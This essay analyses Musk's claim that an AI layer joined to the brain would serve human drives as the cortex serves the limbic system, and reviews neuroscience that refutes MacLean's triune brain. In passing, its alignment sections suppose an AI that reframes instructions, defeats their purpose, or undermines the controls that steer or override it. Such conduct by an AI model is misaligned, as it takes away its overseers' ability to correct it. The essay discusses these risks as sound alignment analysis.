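# AI as a third layer of the brain: the argument that it would serve human drives as the cortex serves the limbic system

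## Where the argument comes from and the anatomy it assumes

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has argued since 2016 that people could live safely with artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than themselves if they joined it to their brains. He reasons by analogy with the existing brain. The cortex, the folded outer sheet that people use to perceive, plan and speak, is much more intelligent than the limbic system, a group of deeper structures traditionally regarded as the seat of emotion. Yet Musk says the cortex spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's drives for food, sex and comfort. If the smarter part of the brain already serves the simpler part, a digital layer smarter than both might serve them too. Musk calls this addition the "tertiary layer".

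The plan depends on a brain-computer interface, a device that records from or stimulates the brain and links it to a computer. Musk launched Neuralink in 2016 to build one. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* describes the design that Neuralink presented in July 2019. The design places hundreds of electrodes deep in the brain and wires them to a hub, which communicates wirelessly with a device behind the ear. The first uses are meant to be medical, such as treating paralysis, and Musk sees them as a step towards merging with AI.

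### The parts of the brain involved

Six structures matter for judging the comparison.

| Structure | Where it lies | What it is best known for |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The outer sheet of the brain, about two millimeters thick | Perception, voluntary movement, language, planning |
| Amygdala | An almond-shaped cluster deep in each side of the brain, roughly level with the ear | Fear, anxiety and other emotional reactions |
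| Hippocampus | A curved structure just behind the amygdala | Forming new memories |
| Hypothalamus | A small region at the base of the brain, just above the brainstem | Hunger, thirst, body temperature, sex, hormones |
| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord | Breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, alertness |
| Basal ganglia, including the striatum | Clusters of cells deep in each half of the brain | Choosing and starting actions, habits, learning from reward |

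Anatomists disagree about which structures to group as the "limbic system", though nearly every list includes the amygdala and hippocampus. Musk uses the term loosely. His usual examples of limbic drives are those for food, rest and sex, which involve the hypothalamus and brainstem at least as much as the amygdala or hippocampus. He is probably best read as meaning whatever part of the brain produces basic urges.

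AI is counted as the third layer, not the fourth, because the blogger Tim Urban left the brainstem out of his account of Musk's thinking. His long 2017 essay for Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, borrowed its anatomy from the neurologist Paul MacLean, who divided the brain into a reptilian brainstem, a limbic system that came with the mammals, and a cortex on top. Urban then dropped the brainstem from the discussion on the ground that it runs quietly in the background.

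### From symbiosis to service

The comparison began as Musk's answer to his own worry about AI. In 2014 he had called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and at the Code Conference, a technology meeting, in 2016 he predicted that even a mild outcome would leave people like pets. Business Insider reported that he did not "love the idea of being a house cat" and thought an AI layer was perhaps the best solution. *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (Digital Trends, 2016) quotes him more fully. Musk said that people have a limbic system and a cortex, and could add "a third layer, above the cortex", which would work "symbiotically" with the rest of them, as the cortex already does with the limbic system. He did not specify whether the AI layer would serve the rest of the person or the other way round.

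Musk went further in his conversations with Urban, saying that an AI in tight enough symbiosis with a person would be that person, not an "other". It would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Urban explained that people say they are hungry, never that their limbic system is, and that they would likewise think of a solution from their AI as their own idea. Musk thought this depended on the speed of the connection, because an AI would go its own way if communicating with people was too slow. Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than a brain, no matter how good the link was. Musk granted that a faster link would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". Urban was never quite sure that he had grasped the idea, and describes understanding it one night and failing to explain it to a friend the next day.

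Urban's account of the brain fits poorly with Musk's later use of the comparison, in which the cortex contentedly serves the limbic system. The essay describes a struggle that the cortex ought to win. The limbic system is the source of urges that people regret, and growing up more or less means gaining control over it.

In September 2018, Musk told Joe Rogan on his podcast that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. Most of the cortex's computing power, he said, goes into keeping the limbic system happy, though people may believe that the thinking part of them is in charge. He also said, as he would again later, that he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either one. Musk thought an AI extension could join this arrangement, and that the result could be good if the link was fast enough to keep the AI from becoming separate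 in practice. If billions of people had such extensions, the future would, in his view, reflect "the sum of human will".

The same year, in an interview for Axios' television program, reported in the outlet's *Elon Musk*, he said that symbiosis would keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence. He also said that people already have a tertiary layer of sorts in their phones, computers and watches. On this view, an implant would speed up an existing connection.

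### The 2019 interview

Musk gave the fullest statement of the argument in November 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*. Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts the interview podcast, suggested three ways of escaping the dangers of AI: safety research, settling other planets, and merging with machines. Musk first complained that too little money went into AI safety and asked for a government agency to oversee AI, like those that oversee food, drugs and aircraft. He made the argument about layers later in the conversation.

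Musk describes the human brain as "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it". The monkey brain is the limbic system, which produces impulses, and the computer is the cortex, which works constantly to satisfy them. He said that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", though one would expect the reverse. In this account, people miss this because their explanation of what they are doing also comes from the cortex, and it is more flattering.

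Musk then added that the limbic system has "no comprehension" of what the cortex is doing. It is merely hungry, tired, angry or aroused, and passes the impulse on. His example was sex without the aim of having children. People put an enormous amount of thought into it, and he saw no explanation except that it pleases the limbic system.

A standard fear about superintelligence is that people could not supervise a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. The comparison is relevant to this fear because, in Musk's account, the cortex serves the limbic system's drives even though the limbic system does not follow any of the cortex's reasoning.

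Musk then argued that although the cortex is very intelligent and the limbic system is not, "yet they work together well", so well that nobody wants to give up either. He therefore saw "room for optimism" that a digital superintelligence could be vastly more intelligent than the cortex and still coexist peacefully with both older layers. This conclusion is weaker than his premises. He had just said that the dumb part controls the smart part, but he hoped for peaceful coexistence with the third layer, which is possible even if nobody controls it.

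Musk also put the odds low. When Fridman asked whether he hoped Neuralink would let people merge with ever-improving AI, Musk replied that the chance was "above zero percent". The exchange then turned into a joke from *Dumb and Dumber*, with odds that start at one in a million and might shorten to one in ten, depending on how fast Neuralink made progress. These odds concern whether Neuralink can provide the link. Musk gave none for whether a linked superintelligence would go on behaving as the cortex does.

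### The 2024 interview

By August 2024, when Musk returned to Fridman's podcast, Neuralink had put implants into two people, both with spinal cord damage. Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk replied that they might serve as a "source of will". In his account, the limbic system supplies a reason to do something, which passes through the cortex to the tertiary layer of phones and laptops. He cited dating apps as evidence that this already happens, saying that gigawatts of computing power now go to the same end as so much human thought. In a benign future, he said, AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". This goes beyond coexistence, because it gives the third layer the same job as the cortex.

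Fridman doubted that will comes only from the limbic system, saying that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk attributed the desire for power to the limbic system too, and agreed that some people care about suffering. But he also said there are "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals", and that his own was to understand the universe. This is a significant concession, because a cortex with its own goals does more than serve the limbic system.

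A little later Musk himself gave a counterexample, in which the cortex overrules the limbic system. He said engineers keep too many parts because they remember the pain of removing one they turned out to need. His own rule is to delete more than seems wise and put some of it back, which he described as "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". He also said that Neuralink might help with AI safety, but that he would not call it a "panacea".

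### What Musk now says about control

Musk's more recent statements are gloomier about control. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reported in July 2025 that he would want to be around to see the outcome even if it was bad. In a post that Futurism picked up, he wrote that AI is "obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", using gamers' slang for defeating something with a single blow, which suggests that AI would overpower the limbic system rather than serve it. He added that he still expected the birth rate to rise, because "we're gonna program it that way".

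Musk made the clearest statement in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that he did not expect people to be "in control of something that is vastly more intelligent than humans". If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, it would be "foolish to assume" that anyone could keep control of it, but people could try to give it the right values. The mission of his AI company, xAI, is to understand the universe, and Musk reasoned that a system with that aim would keep humanity going because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel pointed out that humans also try to understand the universe but are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans have at least set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them.

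In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) gave Musk credit for admitting that humans would lose control, but thought little of his remedy. He argued that an AI looking for interesting things could find or make many that are more interesting than humans left to themselves.

Musk has held to this position through 2026. In July he told *The Economist* that it would be presumptuous to think people could control a superintelligence, and that they might lose control within a decade, according to InternetUA's *Люди більше не контролюватимуть суперінтелект* (2026). In September, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that humans could lose control of AI and called for slower development, Musk posted his support, as 北京日报's *人类可能会失去对人工智能的控制？* (2026) reported. In an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson that aired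 in October, he compared people facing AI to chimpanzees facing people, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). Asked who would control AI, he said it would control itself, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li milyarder Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*.

These statements fit the earlier argument badly. In 2019 Musk argued that a gap in intelligence does not settle who is in charge, and he used the limbic system as proof. In 2026 he infers the loss of control from the gap alone. The two positions are compatible if the warnings are about AI that is separate from people and the hope was only about AI joined to them. The record from 2018 supports this reading. Musk told Rogan "we will not control it" shortly before he described merging as the best scenario, and he told Axios that people might end up like the other great apes, confined to small corners of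 the world. Merging was meant to prevent that. But when Patel asked him what relation people should have to a much larger population of AIs, Musk talked about the AIs' values and later about tools for tracing errors in their reasoning. He did not mention an implant. A change of mind by the comparison's best-known advocate is not evidence against it, because the comparison depends on facts about brains and machines.

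Musk's own predictions may explain part of the shift. He told Urban in 2017 that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged interface. In August 2024 he guessed that people would become full cyborgs in 10 to 15 years, and in February 2026 he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six. If both guesses are right, AI will pass that point two to eight years before people become full cyborgs.

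## The argument in premises, and what serving could mean

Musk has put the argument forward a piece at a time, in interviews, and has never set it out in order. Written as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain has an older part that supplies drives and a newer part that is more intelligent.
2. The newer part serves the older part.
3. It does so even though it is far more intelligent.
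4. An AI joined closely enough to the brain would stand to the cortex as the cortex stands to the older part.
5. So the AI would serve human drives.

The first three premises are claims about brains, which neuroscientists can check. The fourth is a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. Musk made that forecast in Wait But Why in 2017, on the condition that the link between the brain and the machine was fast.

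Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. In premise 4, the AI serves the cortex, so it serves the drives only indirectly, through the cortex. The conclusion would follow if the cortex did nothing but serve the drives, but people also use computers to resist their own urges. Someone who installs an app to block gambling sites is using a machine to serve the cortex against the limbic system, whereas dating apps, Musk's example, serve the limbic system. The argument therefore also has to assume that the cortex would never use the AI against the drives. Musk made this assumption harder to defend when he conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that some human goals are more cerebral.

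### A possibility or a prediction

On a weak reading, the argument shows only that a less capable system can govern a more capable one, so the more intelligent system does not always end up in charge. One real case is enough to establish this, so the argument needs only its first three premises and no claims about AI.

On the strong reading, human drives would govern the AI layer. This reading also requires premise 4 and the assumption about the cortex's other goals. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Musk said only that "perhaps" such a layer could coexist with the other two, which suggests the weak reading. The case for building implants to make AI safer relies on the strong reading, since a mere possibility gives little reason to expect that an implant would help.

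The weak reading could survive even if Musk is wrong about the brain, because there may be other examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, offered one in August 2025. He called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of such control, and he wants developers to give AI something like a mother's concern (Fortune, 2025). If Musk is right about the cortex, it is a second model. Hinton's example also shows how limited such control can be. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides whether it needs milk or a doctor, and she puts it back in the cot when it would rather stay up.

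How far a possibility proof helps with AI depends on what "plausible" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two senses: a plausible conclusion may have some degree of probability, or there may only be good enough grounds to investigate it. Its example of a modest argument is from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and thought it not unreasonable that they might have life. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found this "not unplausible" because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the properties of planets that might matter. Both reactions apply to Musk's argument. It is hard to refute if it claims only that the idea is worth investigating. Anyone who claims that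 the conclusion is probable has to deal with how little is known about a superintelligence wired to a brain.

### Five things that "serves" can mean

Musk never defined "serves" or "in service to", and people use such words for quite different relations. The table lists five of these relations and applies each to three familiar pairs. In each pair, A is the party that supposedly serves B.

| What "A serves B" could mean | Furnace (A) and thermostat (B) | Employee (A) and ignorant owner (B) | Human host (A) and gut bacterium (B) |
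|---|---|---|---|
| A's goals come from B | Loosely: the thermostat holds the target temperature | In part: the owner sets tasks, but the employee has other motives | No |
| B's signals trained A | No | A little, through pay and praise | No |
| B can override A | Yes | Yes, while the law backs the owner | No |
| A and B survive or die together | No | No | The bacterium needs the host, but the host can lose it |
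| A's work happens to benefit B | No, it benefits the household | Usually | Yes |

A thermostat is little more than a temperature sensor and a switch, but it completely controls a furnace thousands of times more powerful. It gains nothing from this control, since it would work just as well in a cold house. The example is not evidence for or against premise 3, because a furnace has no intelligence and cannot look for a way around the switch.

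The employee can look for a way around. Suppose someone who knows no chemistry inherits a drug company and keeps its chief chemist. The owner can dismiss the chemist, but only because courts and banks recognize the owner's rights, and only if the owner notices something is wrong. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants a job done, and the agent who does it has other interests and knows things the principal does not. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, points out that research on such problems has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. The models in this research usually assume perfectly rational agents already.

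That would support premise 3 if the models included ignorant owners, but they rarely do. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, searched at length, asked several specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The great majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and most assume that somebody will enforce the contract. So Hanson's observation holds mainly for owners who are about as shrewd as their employees and can rely on a court. One reader of the post replied that with AI the contract is only a metaphor. Designers would directly set what the system is motivated to do, and no court would have to enforce it. This is a fair point, but it describes a different relation, in which the owner chooses what the chemist wants rather than overriding the chemist.

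Benefit is the only feature of service in a person's relation to their gut bacteria. Whenever a person eats, part of the meal feeds the bacteria. The person is far more intelligent than they are and puts a good deal of thought into getting food, so if benefit were all that mattered, people would be the servants of their bacteria. But people take no orders from them, and a course of antibiotics can kill large numbers without the patient even thinking about it.

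Much of Musk's evidence shows only who benefits. The amount of thought that goes into sex and food, for example, shows that the limbic system benefits from the cortex's work, but not whether it could do anything if the cortex turned to something else. Musk clearly means more than benefit, since in his account the limbic system also determines what the cortex pursues. His argument requires subordination, a lasting relation in which one system sets another's goals and can correct them.

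The other relations in the table can support subordination, but they are not the same as it. Training, for example, is one way of giving a system goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how different innate rewards lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and humans to learn social deception, even though the parts of their brains that do the learning have largely the same structure. But a trained system can end up with goals its trainer did not intend.

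The power to override is also not enough if the stronger party gets to interpret its orders. *Alignment as Neural Integration* (2026), a forum post that also compares AI to a cortex answering to human drives, argues that obedience alone works in simple cases but fails beyond them. A powerful enough cortex could reframe its instructions, follow them to the letter while defeating their purpose, or act where the limbic system cannot judge the outcome. The post favors having human values shape the AI's plans as they form, as it says limbic signals do in the brain.

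A commenter on the post thought it had missed a more basic difference. The cortex and the drives share a body, and neither can live without the other, while a superintelligence might be able to run a civilization without humans. That difference is serious, but sharing a fate would not settle who is in charge either, just as being tied to the same rope does not settle which of two climbers picks the route.

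### What an argument from analogy needs

The argument from analogy compares the cortex's relationship to the older part of the brain with the AI's relationship to the cortex. In the first relationship, the smarter partner serves the other. Because the two relationships are alike in certain known ways, the argument concludes that the smarter partner serves the other in the second as well.

Counting similarities doesn't show whether an argument by analogy is any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Being the same color is a relation between swans that has the same logical properties as congruence between line segments. For instance, if one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments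 do too, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

An argument from analogy must connect the features two cases share with the further feature it infers. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set three requirements. The two cases must have observable similarities, the shared features must be causally connected with the further one in the known case, and the new case must not be known to differ in anything essential. Physicists once modeled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. By Hesse's standard, this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Her causal requirement is too strict for mathematics, where good analogies don't involve causes. Paul Bartha's looser version requires the arguer to state what connects the shared features to the further one in the known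 case, and the new case must have no critical difference that would break the connection.

Musk's comparison does badly on the first of these. Like the cortex, the AI would be newer and far more intelligent than its partner, and would have a fast link to it. Being newer does not make something a servant. Greater intelligence, if it has any effect, makes service less likely, and the encyclopedia discusses a case with the same structure. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some people take as a reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is also cold today, but cold is bad for life, so this similarity does not help the argument. Mars was probably a better place for life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and less like Antarctica. The microbes do show that cold does not rule out life. The cortex could similarly show that greater intelligence does not rule out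 service, which is the weak reading again.

Musk treats the speed of the link between a brain and an AI as what decides whether the AI becomes part of the person or acts independently. But a thick band of nerve fibers joins the two halves of the brain, and nobody concludes from this that one half serves the other. The pseudonymous writer niplav raised a related objection in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), that an implant gives a fixed advantage because it speeds up what a person could already do at a keyboard. If it makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain.

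A defender of the strong reading therefore has to identify something other than speed that keeps the cortex serving the drives. The drives might set its goals, train it, overrule it or share its fate. Whichever of these explains why the cortex serves the drives would also have to hold between a person and an AI.

### Is the comparison "leaky"?

niplav also attacked the comparison itself. An optimizer, in this debate, is a system that looks for whatever actions best achieve its goal. The feared situation has two of them, humans and an AI, with different goals and very unequal intelligence. niplav called the comparison "leaky", on the ground that it is a poor description of the limbic system to treat it as an optimizer that outsmarts the cortex and pursues other goals.

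Taken literally, this misses Musk's argument. It puts the limbic system in the AI's place and denies that the limbic system is the smarter partner, but in Musk's version the AI corresponds to the cortex, which is the smarter partner.

The objection is much stronger when it starts from where the cortex gets its goals. If they come from the drives, as Musk says, then the brain is not an example of a simple system restraining a cleverer one with different goals. If the cortex has goals of its own, the brain is a better match for the situation people fear with AI, but it is no longer clear that the cortex serves the drives, since people diet, fast and take vows of celibacy. Musk's argument needs the cortex to be independent enough for its service to be reassuring while still depending on the drives enough to serve them.

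A defender's best reply is to concede that the brain does not show that a simple system can control a brilliant rival, but to argue that a brilliant system need not be a rival, because a very capable learner can start without goals and get them from something simpler. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in 2026), describes the brain in much this way. In his account, more than 90 percent of the brain, including the cortex, starts untrained and learns within a lifetime, and a small, mostly innate remainder steers the learning. His division differs from Musk's division between cortex and limbic system because he puts the amygdala among the parts that learn, and it does not depend on which part evolved first. The defender would conclude that engineers should copy the lack of conflicting goals that niplav pointed to.

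I think the reply works, though it changes the argument a good deal.

Premise 4 required only a close connection. The argument now needs a stronger premise, that human drives supply the AI's goals as they supply the cortex's. An implant does not make that true of an AI that a company has already trained for other purposes. niplav complained that nobody had explained what "merging" would consist of, and considered some possibilities. A person's ratings of possible outcomes could serve as the AI's reward. A person could take over part of the AI's thinking, such as long-term planning. Or a person could overwrite the AI's decisions, which would give an AI with other goals a reason to remove that power. Of these, only the ratings are much like what the drives provide to the cortex in Byrnes's account, and people could give ratings without an implant.

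Byrnes does not expect the arrangement to hold by itself either. In a discussion of *Inner alignment in the brain*, he agreed that, without careful effort, an AI built on this plan would end up with fixed values once its cortex-like part was clever enough to undermine the part steering it. People would have to hope those were the values they wanted. To avoid this, the steering part could be more complex than the brain's, and could itself be an AI with tools for inspecting the stronger cortex-like part. Designers could also try to motivate the cortex-like part from the start not to undermine the steering part.

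## The triune brain: were newer layers added to older ones?

Musk's picture of a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it implies that evolution first made a complete older brain and then added a cleverer one that served it. If that is what happened, an AI layer would repeat a step that has already gone well once. The best-known source for this account of brain evolution is Paul MacLean, the neurologist whose anatomy Tim Urban borrowed to explain Musk's thinking.

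### MacLean's three brains

From early childhood, MacLean wondered why people do things they know may get them into trouble, and he thought the question had helped steer his brain research 30 years later. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, he traced it to a Sunday when his father, a Presbyterian minister, caught him climbing over a pew and shouted his name from the pulpit. The boy ran away after the service.

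Paul MacLean formulated the triune brain model in 1959 and gave it that name in the early 1970s. It divides the forebrain into three complexes, which he believed evolution had added one after another.

| Complex | Main structures | What MacLean thought it did | When he thought it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | Basal ganglia | Holding territory, foraging, courtship, displays of dominance | With the reptiles |
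| Paleomammalian ("old mammalian") | Limbic system, including the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus | Emotion, nursing, calling to one another, play | With the early mammals |
| Neomammalian ("new mammalian") | Neocortex | Language, planning, abstract thought | With the later mammals, and most fully in humans |

Urban's essay put the brainstem at the bottom of the stack, but the reptilian structures on MacLean's own list are mainly basal ganglia.

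MacLean also thought that the three complexes had remained semi-independent. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* quotes him as giving each one "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity", along with its own memory and sense of time and space. This would suit Musk's argument in one respect, because service means more if the layer that serves has a mind of its own. But MacLean thought that the three brains struggled for dominance, which he used to explain why humans are capable of both great good and great evil. Even if he was right, his model would support only half of what Musk needs, because the newer brain joins the older one without reliably serving it.

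The label "reptilian" came from early twentieth-century comparative anatomy. Anatomists then believed that basal ganglia made up most of the forebrain in reptiles and birds, so it was reasonable to see the same structures in humans as inherited from reptiles. MacLean also ran his own experiments, in which he removed one of the supposed brains from hamsters, lizards, turkeys, squirrel monkeys and other animals and watched how their behavior changed. One male monkey stopped making aggressive displays at its reflection, which it had taken for a rival, after MacLean removed its "lizard brain".

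McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, which describes these experiments, reports that critics accused MacLean of trying to prove his theory instead of trying to disprove it, and offered other explanations for his results. The monkey experiment is also weak evidence about how the brain evolved. It suggests that a male monkey needs its basal ganglia to make the display, which could be true whether those structures are old or new.

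### How the idea spread

The writer Arthur Koestler made the model central to *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), where he blamed human destructiveness on old brain structures that overpower newer ones. The astronomer Carl Sagan heard MacLean speak at a conference in 1971 and wrote to him, comparing the three brains to Plato's divisions of society. Sagan suggested that if the model was true, people should be able to confirm it by introspection, or perhaps with a psychotropic drug. He presented the idea as speculation in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), but the book won a Pulitzer Prize and many readers took the idea of a lizard brain as fact. MacLean later wrote that being discovered by the popular media was one of the worst things in the world.

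MacLean published his full account, *The Triune Brain in Evolution*, in 1990. By then, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society, neuroscientists already knew that many of its ideas were wrong.

Psychologists were slower to give the model up. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen examined 20 introductory psychology textbooks from 2009 to 2017. Fourteen discussed brain evolution, and 86 percent of those contained at least one error associated with the triune model. Only two described brain evolution as specialists understand it. Salon's *No, you don’t have a “lizard brain”* (2020) quotes the three researchers as saying that the belief "lacks any foundation in evolutionary biology". They suspect it survives because people do sometimes feel overwhelmed by emotion, and because it fits much older ideas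 of human nature, such as Plato's three-part soul. The model has also appeared in university publicity. The University of Sydney's *Disentangling the evolved brain from its primitive state* (2022) made MacLean's triune brain central to its account of how people respond to danger.

### How old the parts are

MacLean got the order of arrival wrong for all three complexes.

The basal ganglia are older than reptiles. The earliest jawed fish had them, according to Scientific American, and they probably evolved before jaws did. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, notes that lampreys, which are jawless fish, have the same circuits in every detail anatomists have examined so far. The ancestors of lampreys and humans split about 520 million years ago, some 200 million years before the ancestors of mammals split from those of living reptiles and birds. In Cisek's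 account, these circuits selected between competing kinds of behavior based on expected reward, which is a more general function than storing a reptile's instincts.

The limbic structures are also older than mammals. Reptiles have them, and Cisek traces the hippocampus to a region that early vertebrates used to navigate. The hypothalamus is much older. Cisek derives it from a cluster of cells at the top of a cup-shaped sea animal that lived more than 750 million years ago. Those cells sensed chemicals and light and released hormones that governed the animal's general state, such as whether it was awake. The details of this scenario are hypothetical, though several lines of evidence support it. In the worm-like ancestor of the vertebrates, the central nervous system was mostly a simple hypothalamus, a hindbrain and a spinal cord, which together made the animal swim. MacLean's second layer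 therefore includes what is probably the oldest part of the forebrain.

MacLean's account of behavior has held up no better. He reportedly said it was hard to imagine "a lonelier and more emotionally empty being than a crocodile". Font (2025), in *Reptiles*, replies that researchers have observed dedicated parental care, cooperative breeding and even play in living reptiles. Font also says the common ancestor of all living vertebrates already had all three supposed layers in some form.

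The neocortex is the best candidate for a new layer, since only mammals have its six-layered structure. But every main branch of the mammals has it, including those that lay eggs, so it did not arrive late in mammalian history. It also has a clear forerunner in the pallium, the tissue that forms the roof of the forebrain in all vertebrates. The neocortex develops from the upper part of the pallium, and in reptiles part of the same tissue becomes a small cortex with three layers. Even the lamprey's pallium has a map of the visual field, areas that receive signals from the body, and a motor area that produces a variety of movements when researchers stimulate it. Cisek accepts that lampreys could have evolved these areas separately, but thinks the detailed wiring suggests that they were inherited from a common ancestor.

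The reason this tissue grew so much in mammals is uncertain, but it may partly be the way nerve fibers enter it from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. The fibers run along the surface in reptiles and birds, but in mammals they enter at right angles to it and form columns. Evolution could copy these columns many times without adding much long-distance wiring. The McGill Office for Science and Society borrows a comparison with an elephant's trunk, which is a lengthened snout rather than a new part added on top of a snout.

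MacLean's account of the order in which the layers evolved also treats living animals as stages in a single line of descent, with the lizard standing in for a human ancestor. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen object that animals branched out from common ancestors. The last common ancestor of mammals and lizards lived about 320 million years ago, and both groups have been evolving ever since, so a lizard's brain is no more a preserved ancestral brain than a human's is.

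### Chickens, geckos and mice

Researchers reconstruct the brain of that common ancestor by comparing the brains of its living descendants. Birds are especially useful for this because crows and their relatives match apes in some tests of intelligence, yet birds have no six-layered cortex. In February 2025, *Science* published three comparisons of the pallium in birds, mammals and reptiles. All three distinguish excitatory neurons, which make other cells more active, from inhibitory neurons, which make them less active.

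Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied a circuit that chickens, geckos and mice all have. The circuit's first group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, the second combines them, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. The team reasoned that if the animals had inherited this circuit from a common ancestor, its neurons should form in the same parts of the embryo and in the same order. They injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical that cells take up when they copy their DNA. This marked the neurons that formed around the time of the injection, so the team could later see where they had settled. They compared the results with the known sequence in mice.

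The sequences differed. In mice, the combining neurons form last. In the chick's main sensory region, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form are not part of the circuit. In a second chick region, the time a neuron forms does not predict its role. Geckos have one circuit that forms much as in mammals and another that forms as in the chick's main region. The gecko evidence is thin, with only two or three embryos for each injection time.

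The team also measured which genes were active in individual neurons that had formed early in development, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. When they pooled the cells and sorted them by gene activity, the inhibitory neurons fell into four groups, each a mixture of the two species. The excitatory neurons fell into six, four of which came almost entirely from one species. The team concluded that birds and mammals had evolved the circuit separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compared the two versions to the wings of birds and bats.

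Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued cell types in the chicken pallium and compared them with catalogues for mice and reptiles. Birds share most inhibitory types with the other animals. They also share the excitatory types of the hippocampus, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only mammals have a limbic system. Excitatory types elsewhere in the pallium have mostly diverged. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to analyze enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help determine which genes a cell switches on. The enhancers of inhibitory neurons were very similar across species, while the similarity of those in excitatory neurons varied.

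All three teams also found the same exception in the mesopallium, a part of the bird brain whose excitatory neurons resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

How much of the neocortex counts as new depends partly on definitions. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues treat neurons in two species as inherited counterparts only if they come from the same region of the embryo. In the dissertation behind the chicken catalogue, *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*, Zaremba (2025) found some matching excitatory types in different regions in different species, and describes the overall pattern as a mosaic. Neither view supports MacLean's layers, because the neocortex has inhibitory cells much like those of birds and reptiles, some excitatory cells with likely counterparts in birds, and others that changed a great deal after the lineages separated.

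The chick's main sensory region fits the triune model especially poorly. It develops from the lower part of the pallium, which in mammals mostly produces part of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. So birds do some of their most sophisticated processing with tissue that in mammals largely forms structures MacLean classed as limbic.

### What defenders can keep

Few specialists defend MacLean's history, but some still find a rough division between old and new useful. The McGill Office for Science and Society grants that the term "lizard brain" may help a therapist explain impulses to a patient, though it also spreads a myth. *The cost of language*, an article on language circuits, goes further and keeps the "old brain" as a scientific idea. It describes the midbrain and brainstem as the commanding regions of the mammalian brain because they receive information from all the senses and can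 organize the movements an animal needs to survive. On this view, the cortex adds computing capacity and refines what the older regions do. This is close to Musk's picture, except that Musk puts the limbic system in charge instead of the midbrain and brainstem.

Defenders are also right that the neocortex grew enormously. The human brain is about five times as large as that of a typical mammal of the same size, and in primates the neocortex grew out of proportion to the rest of the brain. According to Cisek, this growth gave primates specialized areas for reaching, grasping and directing their gaze. But the growth occurred within a structure that mammals already had, and each area kept its old connections to the senses, the basal ganglia and the centers for movement.

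A more careful defense would drop the idea of three brains and keep the hierarchy. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that evolution elaborated existing circuits and also added new ones, while many ancient circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem remained essential. In this account, the cortex controls behavior only through older motor centers. This is good evidence that the cortex depends on older parts to produce behavior, but it doesn't show that those parts set the cortex's goals.

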